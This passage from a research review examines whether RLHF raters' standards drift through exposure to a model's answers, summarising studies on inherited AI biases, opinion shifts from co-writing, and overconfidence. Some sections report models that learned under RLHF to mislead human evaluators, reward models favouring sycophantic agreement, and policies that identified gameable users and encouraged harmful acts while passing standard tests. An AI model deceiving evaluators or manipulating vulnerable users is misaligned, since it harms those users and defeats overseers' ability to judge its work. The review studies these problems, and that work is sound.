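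Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues did something close to a reward model refresh. GPT-4o had written 100 ideas for each participant, and a second AI evaluator had used a fixed formula to pick six for the first wave. The researchers then fitted this evaluator to the first-wave ratings of 41 faculty members and had it pick six ideas from the same pool for the second wave. The second six scored 0.29 points higher than the first six. To correct for drift, the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the control idea from the change on the AI ideas. The adjusted change was −0.156, with an interval from −0.766 to 0.454.

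They conclude that the gain was transient and disappeared once they corrected for drift. I don't think the data support a conclusion that firm, because the interval for the corrected gain includes both zero and the uncorrected gain of 0.29. The correction also relies on a single control idea per person and assumes that whatever raised that idea's score raised the scores of the AI ideas equally. On average, 2.78 of the six ideas appeared in both waves, which leaves less room for improvement. Among ideas that appeared only once, the uncorrected gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was again not significantly different from zero.

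The study also doesn't show that the AI ideas caused the rise, because everyone read them. Participants may have become familiar with the survey, or read new papers in the meantime. Contrast may also explain the rise. Participants rated the human-written idea well above the AI ones in both waves, so reading a dozen weaker ideas might have made it look better, much as the bad dog's record made a detour look good. The scores of ideas shown earlier in the same survey didn't predict the control's rating, but the researchers say they can't rule out an effect carried over from the first wave with this design.

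A separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas again in the second wave, and their scores rose by an average of 0.13 (interval −0.24 to 0.51). Zhang and her co-authors take this as exploratory evidence that repeating the survey doesn't by itself raise ratings. But this group also read AI ideas, so it can't serve as an unexposed comparison, and its interval includes a rise as large as the control's.

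The study also tested directly for a weight shift, which none of the others did. The researchers predicted each overall score from the eight narrower ones and checked whether any quality counted for more or less in the second wave. They found no significant change, but the smallest p-value was 0.071 after correction for testing eight qualities, so modest changes could have gone undetected.

The survey put every idea into the same template so that the AI and human ideas would not differ in style. This is a larger problem for the question of raters, because a participant who had come to like an AI system's writing style would have had little chance to show it. If she had begun to find its phrasing clearer, her clarity scores would have risen, but the weight she put on clarity would have stayed the same.

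### Impressions of a system that never changed

Raters also form an overall opinion of the model, which may determine how carefully they check it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with simulated or fixed systems that were right 80% of the time throughout, so any change that participants noticed was in their own impressions.

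In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as correct or incorrect, while others also redrew the boxes. Half of each group believed that the system was learning from their feedback. Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first round and the third. People who redrew boxes had a more negative impression of how the system had changed, but believing that it was learning made no significant difference.

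In the first experiment, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust and a borderline effect on estimated accuracy. The abstract's stronger claim, that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy in this kind of task, rests on the same team's earlier study from 2020.

The second and third experiments used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced its choice. The researchers had sabotaged it to treat "hardware" and two other computing terms as signs of history. Some participants gave no feedback that they thought would change the program, some corrected its decisions, and some also rewrote its list of words. The second experiment had 144 crowdworkers, and the third had 94 students and balanced the order of the passages. In both, participants' estimates of the program's accuracy rose over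 the rounds whatever feedback they gave, and the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how objective the task is. A box around a tree is plainly wrong, and correcting it makes the error memorable. But no list of five words is uniquely right, so people may gradually adjust their idea of a relevant word to match the program's output. Consistent with this, participants in the third experiment rated the word lists as more relevant in the last round than in the first.

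That comes close to a rater growing to like a model's habits, and it happened in a session of about 24 minutes. But no participants rated lists from a different program, so they may have grown to like highlighted words in general, or got used to the scale. Honeycutt and his co-authors also acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within one experiment. The text task differed from the face task in other ways, such as offering explanations.

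In labelling, the estimates of accuracy matter mostly because they can cause misjudgements. The first experiment suggests that telling a rater her labels train the model probably won't by itself convince her that the model has become more reliable. However, participants who were told that the system was updating were only mildly convinced that it used their feedback correctly.

### From lower scores to different weights

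The scores for the dog's detour, the stricter ethics verdicts and the possible rise in the control idea's scores all look like leniency shifts, some upwards and some downwards. So do the higher relevance ratings that Honeycutt's students gave the word lists. The simplest explanation for each is that people moved the zero point of their scale. None of these experiments shows people giving more weight to one quality and less to another.

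Range effects are the most plausible way for one kind of shift to lead to the other. In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory*, in which people judge an item by where it lies between the lowest and highest items in its context, and by its rank among all the items there. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that two experiments replicated Levari's colour effect and that this theory could predict the effect's size and time course.

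Under the range part of the theory alone, an answer of quality 6 lies two-thirds of the way up when answers run from 2 to 8, but only a quarter of the way up when they run from 5 to 9, so the rater has become stricter. The gap between answers of quality 6 and 7 also grows from a sixth of the range to a quarter. She might therefore pick the better one more consistently, but she wouldn't reverse her choice.

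A rater could reverse her preference between two answers if she judges each quality against its own range. Suppose answer A leads by 1 point in accuracy and answer B leads by 1 point in confidence. Once she has placed each quality on its range, she gives accuracy twice the weight of confidence.

| Ranges in recent answers | A's lead in accuracy | B's lead in confidence | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
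| Accuracy 4, confidence 4 | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 | A |
| Accuracy 4, confidence 1 | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 | B |

In the second row, the policy has learned to sound confident almost always, so a small difference in tone now spans the whole range. Each point of confidence therefore counts four times as much as before, which is a weight shift, even though the two answers haven't changed and she would still say that accuracy matters twice as much as confidence. If the range of accuracy narrowed instead, small errors would count for more, which most developers would welcome.

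This example is invented, and none of the experiments above tested it. A rater could just as easily stop noticing tone once it hardly varies, which would give tone less weight in their scores. The growing share of "negligibly better / unsure" verdicts on Llama 2 also counts against full rescaling, because raters who stretched their scale to fit a narrower range of answers would have kept seeing clear differences.

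## Experiments on people who take on an AI system's biases and opinions

Experimenters can test influence more clearly with an AI system that has a known bias than with a changing mix of items. If people's own judgements later show the same bias, and a comparison group's don't, the system is the likely cause. Most of these experiments show people the system's verdicts or opinions, which a rater normally doesn't see. In one, people saw only the system's outputs, which is closer to a rater's position.

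### A small bias, amplified and passed on

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half the sets were sadder and half happier. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on those 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

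The classifier exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy, with participants right only 63% of the time. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with the same 3-point lean added, the lean stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with that lean, it output "more sad" every time, which is the best guess if nothing else predicts the label.

Something similar can happen in RLHF, one stage later. Suppose raters pick the more confident answer 53% of the time and their choices are otherwise random. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fitted to their labels scores the more confident answer only 0.12 points higher. But a policy that maximises the score will choose the confident version every time, unless the penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevents it.

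A new group of 50 people worked alongside the classifier. They first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. The first answer is the important measure because they gave it before seeing the classifier's answer for that set. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last, about three quarters of the way from their starting point to the classifier's rate. The average over all six blocks was 56.3%, a rise of 0.84 standard deviations ($d = 0.84$).

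Three more groups of 50 did the same task with a different partner, or with a false description of the partner.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers, in points | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | An AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| Classifier | A person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | An AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | A person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

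The last row suggests that repeating the task alone doesn't produce the bias. The human partners answered "more sad" only 55% of the time, so they had less bias to pass on, and the result doesn't show that people resist each other's biases. The label "AI" had its largest effect on whether people switched to the answer on the screen. The bias in their own first answers depended on both the label and the real source of the partner's answers.

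Glickman and Sharot's experiment covers only half of their "feedback loop", because they did not retrain the classifier on the last group's answers, as a developer would at a refresh. If they had retrained it on answers from the final block, the new labels would have been biased by 11 points instead of the original 3.

In their second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots were travelling to the right, before seeing an algorithm's estimate on each trial. One algorithm was always correct, one guessed 25 points too high on average, and one was noisy but had no bias. After people had worked with the biased algorithm for 30 trials, their estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before ($d = 0.28$). In a follow-up, 50 people saw only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about 1 point per block.

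The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5 ($d = 0.32$). Practice alone can't explain this, because the researchers varied the order of the algorithms and people's average error was higher with the noisy one, at 14.4 points.

Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but on two standardised measures the biased algorithm had influenced them just as much. If a developer asks raters whether the model has changed their judgement, a "no" is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

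### Looking at a system's output without its verdicts

Someone who calls more sets of faces sad may only have moved her cut-off between happy and sad, which would be another leniency shift. Glickman and Sharot's third experiment is harder to explain that way, because it used a forced choice.

The researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants first completed 100 trials in which they saw six real faces, one from each of six combinations of race and gender, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty of them then viewed the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over 100 trials. The other fifty viewed abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

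The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the group that saw the generated images, and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in the other group. The difference between the two changes was about 7 percentage points ($d = 0.46$, with a 95% interval from 1 to 13). Raising every face's score equally would not have changed the choices, so race and gender must have had more influence on them than before.

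Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the effect of reading a policy's answers. Participants saw output that had a regular feature, received no verdicts and then chose differently among options the system hadn't made. But they were answering a factual question, so they might have taken the images as evidence, however poor, of who does the job, without coming to think that white men make better managers. Similarly, a rater who reads thousands of answers with headings and bullet points could conclude that the company wants them. Her labels would change in the same way as if she had come to like them herself, although a clear instruction might correct her view of what the company wants without changing what she likes.

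### Errors that remain after the advice stops

In the face and dot experiments, the system was still giving answers between judgements. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested people after the AI was removed. In three experiments, people classified samples in a simulated medical task, some of them with recommendations from a biased AI. When those people later worked without the AI, they made the same errors it had made.

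*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports on a later version of this task. Participants saw ten samples of the kind the AI always got wrong, then judged five more of that kind without the AI. According to the paper's full title, warnings reduced the bias that people acquired.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) discusses another study by Vicente's team, with 86 medical students. The AI was right about most cases but systematically wrong about one difficult class. When the students worked without it, they carried over some of its correct guidance, but they also repeated its error and extended it to other cases. According to the paper, the error is equivalent to a shifted threshold on the ratio of dark to light cells. A shifted threshold could therefore explain this result too.

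These tests followed the assisted phase of the same experiment. Glickman and Sharot say that more research is needed to establish how long the effect lasts, so the experiments don't show whether a rater would still have an acquired bias at a reward model refresh weeks later.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) covers four weeks, but it measures how well people judge whether items are true rather than whether they adopt the AI's opinions. In each session, people judged items alone, then in dialogue with an AI, and then alone again on new items. They were more accurate while the AI was helping. Their accuracy on the items they judged alone after the dialogue fell from week to week, and more steeply than on the items they judged before it.

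*Verification Learning Theory* (2026), describing what appears to be the same study, points out that it had no comparison group, so tiredness or harder items could have contributed to the fall. The theory's explanation is that accurate help removes practice, because a person who trusts an assistant can copy its verdict without reading the evidence. That would matter for raters who see an AI's suggestions as they label, but raters who work unaided practise judging on every pair. In either case, a rater who lost skill would make more misjudgements, even though her standards could be unchanged.

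### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Much of what raters decide has no right answer, unlike judgements of faces and tissue samples, so experiments on opinions are also relevant. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest received suggested continuations from GPT-3, a language model that the researchers had secretly prompted to argue one side.

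Each slanted assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would support the assistant's position. Later in the session, after some other questions, participants gave their own view. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone ($d = 0.22$). The critical assistant produced a shift of similar size in the other direction ($d = 0.19$). The task took about six minutes on average.

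Haste doesn't explain the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% whole from the model's suggestions. The slant in the posts was smaller among people who spent four to six minutes writing, but still clear ($d = 0.34$).

Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

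Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because asking earlier might have made people feel committed to their opinions. They found that the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. The comparison between groups is still sound because participants were randomly assigned, but the shift is a reason not to rely on raters' memories of how they used to judge.

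The researchers considered several ways the assistant could have changed people's minds. New arguments probably don't fully explain the change, since the slant was there from the first sentence and didn't build up. Another possible explanation is *self-perception*, in which people with no firm view infer one from what they have just done. A person who has written in favour of social media may conclude that she favours it. Labelling also consists of repeated actions, so a rater who has picked the more confident answer a hundred times, perhaps because it was usually more accurate, might infer that she likes confidence.

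*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that the team repeated the effect on a second topic but had not yet studied how long it lasts. A larger follow-up, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, appeared in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that its topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Scientific American, attitudes moved towards the AI's position even among people who used none of its suggested text. If so, self-perception can't be the only cause, because those people had written nothing on the AI's behalf.

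The follow-up also added the missing baseline. In its second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers recorded opinions weeks before the writing task, and the control group's views did not shift, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Because those weeks came before the exposure, the experiment shows that the new views differed from settled old ones but leaves open whether they lasted.

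Warnings failed in the writing task, whether they came before or after it, but they did reduce the acquired bias in the medical task. This may be because people warned that an AI makes errors can look at a medical sample again but have nothing to check an opinion against. If so, warnings would help raters more with factual errors than with tone.

### Changing expressed preferences by instruction

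People can also change their choices because they have learned a new way of choosing. Learning algorithms assume some rule by which people turn what they value into a preference. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed how people choose on purpose, by trying to make them follow the assumed rule.

Their task was a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants compared short stretches of driving. To see how the rules differ, suppose the destination is 10 moves away, and one path goes three moves straight towards it while the other goes three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin.

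| Rule | Straight path | Coin path | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Partial return*: points earned along the path | −3 | −2 | Coin path |
| *Regret*: points lost compared with the best possible play | 0 | 5 | Straight path |

The coin path loses 5 points because it leaves the vehicle 13 moves away instead of 7, and the coin only partly makes up for that.

Everyone learned the same point values, so what counted as success in the game stayed the same. In the first experiment, each group of about 40 people saw each path's partial return, its regret or neither. Nobody told participants to use the number, but their choices moved significantly towards the rule it reflected. In the second, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. Both kinds of training had a significant effect with only ten people per group, each judging 50 pairs.

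The training transferred only partly to a new game. People who had learned partial return kept using it, but those who had learned regret relied on it no more than the control group did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out and the people who had learned it reported more trouble focusing. Changing just the wording of the question also shifted preferences, but only for some rules in some settings.

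Labels can follow the assumed rule more closely without being more useful. People trained in partial return made choices that fitted that rule better than the control group's, but the reward functions learned from those choices produced comparatively poor driving.

Instruction can therefore also change a rater's labels without changing her standards. The two rules in the game would lead to the same choices in most language-model labelling, where raters judge one answer at a time. But raters also learn how to choose from guidelines, worked examples and on-screen scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which annotators who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted. Raters might do this more as they become aware, over the months, that they are training a model.

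### How far this applies to people whose job is to criticise

Like the recommender studies with displayed predictions, the face and medical experiments are most relevant to labelling tools that show raters an AI's scores, critiques or suggested choice. The findings apply almost directly to those tools, and the bias could carry over to labels the rater later makes without the AI's help.

Raters also see the system differently from participants in the face experiment, who were told that the AI had been trained for the task. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people learned more from the AI when they thought it was better than them. A rater knows that the model is unfinished, and part of her job is to catch its mistakes, which should partly protect her from its influence. This protection would weaken as models improve and she finds fewer mistakes, especially in subjects where she knows less than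 the model.

It is less clear that criticising one part of a text protects a person from the influence of the rest. People who disagreed with Jakesch's assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions and noticed its slant more often. But in the follow-up, even people who rejected every suggestion shifted their opinions. A rater who marks down an answer for a wrong date has also read its other sentences, and the task doesn't require her to examine their tone.

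*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, describes another limit on criticism. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Although the study doesn't establish cause and effect, the same limit applies to pairwise comparisons, because both answers usually come from the policy or a close variant. A rater can reject the worse answer and still never see one written in a different style.

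Some raters write with the model. Meta's raters for Llama 3 could rewrite the preferred answer, which is close to what Jakesch's participants did. A rater who edits a model's paragraph partly adopts its framing, and her edited version becomes training data. If co-writing changes raters more than reading does, the standards of those who rewrite the most should shift the most. A developer could check this in its own records.

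None of these experiments had people read one model's prose for days or weeks and then judge the quality of new answers. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this for style, but it measured people's taste only once. In it, 1,501 people each wrote paragraphs on three political questions, edited an AI's version of each and chose between the two. They preferred the AI's version 63% of the time. Separate readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the AI-assisted ones 9.5 points clearer on a 100-point scale and their writers 7.8 points more confident.

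In a second study, Röttger and colleagues warned writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, among other effects. Writers in the first study had said they would dislike such a distortion, but the warning didn't reliably change how often writers in the second study chose the AI's version. Raters may therefore already prefer the model's style at their first labelling session. A strong preference for polished answers at the first refresh would not be evidence of drift, and even a growing preference could come from AI-assisted writing that raters read elsewhere.

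## Experiments on confident and persuasive answers

RLHF trains a model to win the approval of the people it influences, which none of the experiments in the last section did. Approval can rise because the answers improve or because raters accept more bad ones. Several studies have measured how often raters accept bad answers, but there is less evidence on whether accepting them changes how raters judge the next answer.

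### More approval without more accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

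Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer the passage supported. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. They didn't know which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. In the table, false acceptance is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both models got wrong.

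| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than if they had guessed. They kept trying, using the full three minutes on both reading models and spending slightly longer on programs written after training. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, so the effect was not limited to a few gullible people.

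In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that a realistic training run would do this. They found that the code for the reading task cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the policy couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. They then gave the policy and the reward model the full text, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason step by step. After these changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only this setup of the three and didn't repeat the tests on people.

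In the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and his co-authors reply that popular training software often cuts long inputs short. They add that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters can't check a long document in a few minutes.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes answers harder to judge, but it does less to undermine the measurements of human raters. People did accept many more wrong outputs after training had rewarded a policy for seeming right and given it little chance of being right. A better-built policy would presumably face those conditions only on questions it can't answer. The larger gap for rater drift is that the researchers didn't record how the same people judged other work after rating these outputs.

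### Hedging and agreement

Raters' approval can also differ from accuracy because raters dislike expressions of doubt. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesized that people more readily believe a statement made with confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a preference in four public comparison datasets, one of them synthetic. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% versus 2.72%.

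So the labels penalised doubt without rewarding emphasis, and plain statements did best. An open-source reward model trained on these datasets scored the three styles in the same order, with averages of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) retested that reward model and tested four newer ones. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it opened with an expression of doubt. When the right answer opened with doubt, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

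Fein and his co-authors say a good judge would rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, then hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers last. By that standard, a judge may mark down a needless hedge but shouldn't prefer a wrong answer because it expresses no doubt. They tested reward models, which can acquire biases from other parts of their training, so their results don't establish that human raters still penalise hedging.

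In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed that reward models often score an answer that agrees with the user above a correct one, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. Fein and colleagues tested whether this persists by adding a suggested answer to the user's message, using only questions that the reward model could otherwise get right. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models scored agreement higher between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation could reduce the bias against hedging. The same technique failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without harming something else, such as agreement with users who were right.

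An answer that repeats a rater's opinion is more likely to preserve that opinion than to change it, so the effect is closer to lock-in than to visible drift. The policy also needs some indication of what she thinks to give such an answer.

### Unequal effects across users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied policies that have much more information about the person judging them. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, over repeated rounds of conversation and training. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some, whom the researchers call gameable, rewarded encouragement to do the harmful thing.

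Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to identify them from their background information and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests rarely contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

A hypothetical example shows why information about the rater matters so much. Suppose 2 out of 100 raters score a flattering answer 1, the other 98 score it −1, and all of them score a plain answer 0. A policy that can't tell the raters apart would average −0.96 by flattering everyone, so training steers it towards plain answers. A policy that can tell them apart can raise its average to 0.02 by flattering those two and giving the rest plain answers.

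Williams and colleagues therefore think paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because a policy usually has no information about who will judge its answer and can only learn what works on average. They make an exception for raters who converse with the model themselves. Llama 2's raters, for example, wrote their own prompts, which could reveal a lot about them.

All the users in this study were simulated, so it shows how training responds to such feedback but not how many people give it. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen's experiment but accept that production systems trained on user feedback have misled people. Carroll is an author of both papers. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, covered in the next section, involved feedback of this kind.

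### How much persuasion remains after months

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion right after a conversation and again months later. The experts, who included 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers, tried to persuade ordinary participants in online studies. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again.

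The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI.

A confident tone doesn't explain the AI systems' advantage. They used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for both didn't reduce their lead. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

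The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 people re-rated the proposals. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

This result gives some reason to expect rater drift, since about a seventh of the effect of one short conversation lasted for months, and a rater has far more than one. But it may not apply to ordinary answers, because the researchers had instructed these systems to change people's minds about a stated issue, and an answer about tax or recipes doesn't contain arguments for its own style.

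### Why most of this is misjudgement

Most of these findings concern misjudgement rather than a change in standards. Wen's evaluators had to say which answer was correct, and they earned more for getting it right. Someone who learned the solution would have no reason to keep choosing a wrong answer. The researchers didn't show people the solutions to test this, but the correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. With more time, people applying the same standard reached better verdicts.

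Reward models' preference for wrong answers that agree with the user, to the extent that it comes from raters, probably also reflects misjudgement. A rater who believed the user's false claim would presumably change her rating if she learned it was false.

The case of hedging is less clear. A rater might find expressions of doubt tiresome even when they are justified, and learning the facts wouldn't change her mind. Her dislike would then be a matter of standards, but Zhou's datasets don't show that exposure to a policy caused it, and she may have disliked hedging from the start.

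Some of Hackenburg's participants changed their political attitudes because of false claims and might change back if someone corrected them. Others were persuaded by true arguments they hadn't heard before, and would have no reason to change back.

### How misjudgement could turn into drift

If a rater keeps accepting wrong but confident answers, her standards could change in two ways. She could learn to trust a confident tone in itself, or her mistakes could become a habit because nobody corrects them.

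A rater who trusts a confident tone starts out believing that confident answers are more accurate. If she keeps favouring the confident answer even when she knows the other is at least as accurate, the weight she gives to tone itself has shifted.

Zhou and colleagues also ran experiments on how people acquire this trust. Participants saw hard questions about capital cities, each answered by an imaginary AI called Marvin, and decided whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up later. They earned a point for relying on a right answer and lost a point for relying on a wrong one. Each group had 25 people, who played 50 rounds and got feedback after each one.

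In one group, Marvin's confident answers were always right and its hedged ones always wrong. People relied on confident answers 94% of the time in the early rounds and 99% after about 20 rounds, while their reliance on hedged answers fell from 7% to about 1%. They already had most of this trust when they arrived. In a separate test without feedback, people who saw only the opening words of an answer relied on it nearly 90% of the time if it was phrased confidently or as a plain statement.

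A second group saw five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Feedback made these people warier, and they relied on confident answers less, 81% of the time over those rounds. They didn't recover completely in the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's tone was again a perfect guide to whether an answer was right. They made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a third group, for whom Marvin had hedged five right answers.

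The experiment therefore suggests that people can learn to trust or distrust a tone within about an hour of work, and that some of this learning persists after its cause is gone. It doesn't show that they come to value the tone for itself, since they earned points only for accuracy. The groups were also small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to screen out careless ones, which may make the learning look clearer than it was.

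Raters seldom get feedback on whether their verdicts were right. Without it, a rater can judge how reliable a tone is only from her own earlier verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

Suppose confident and hedged answers are each right 60% of the time, and she accepts every right answer. She also accepts 65% of the wrong confident answers and 41% of the wrong hedged ones. (The 65% and 41% match the first row of the table above, where they describe a model after and before training, not two tones.) She therefore judges 86% of confident answers and 76% of hedged ones to be right. Confidence doesn't indicate accuracy here, but she learns from experience to trust it, and only someone with the true results could show her that both figures should be 60%.

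Experiments give some support to parts of this process. Hackenburg's participants felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so people who are misled may not notice anything that would prompt a correction. In the reading task, Wen's evaluators accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained, though Wen and colleagues call that result preliminary.

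Trusting raters also seem to miss more errors, which would make a tone they trust look even more reliable. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Those who had been more favourable to AI in a survey a week earlier missed more of its errors, and bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. But the researchers didn't assign people their attitudes, so something else about the favourable participants could explain the result. Participants also held these attitudes before the task, whereas raters who learn to trust a tone would do so while rating.

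Other evidence suggests that the process might stall or reverse. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than humans overall. They also cite a study in which people relied on a system more if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Raters who started with an early, clumsy version of a model may therefore stay suspicious for a long time, while newcomers who start with a polished version may trust it sooner. If so, replacing raters would protect against drift less well than it did in the small model of a drifting rater.

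Persuasion can also fade without any correction, as most of it did among Hackenburg's participants. The follow-up doesn't show how quickly the effect declined, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much would remain after the few weeks between two refreshes. Those participants had also finished their conversations, whereas a working rater keeps reading the model's answers every day.

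## What records from real labelling and deployed assistants show

Real labelling jobs and public chatbots expose people to a model's answers for weeks or months, far longer than most experiments do. Their records are harder to interpret than experimental results because the answers, the instructions and the people often changed at the same time.

### The same item, weeks later

The simplest useful record is of one person labelling the same item twice. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had bilingual crowdworkers judge whether 96 short texts were hateful, then do so again two to eight weeks later. The 22 who passed every attention check gave the same label both times in 74.5% of cases, with individuals ranging from 20.0% to 91.6%. Half of the texts switched between English and German for the second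 round, but that didn't make people less consistent.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found almost the same figure, 74.2%, when 16 crowdworkers repeated four language tasks after two weeks. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so people may be more consistent on ordinary texts. Of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, only 56 reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

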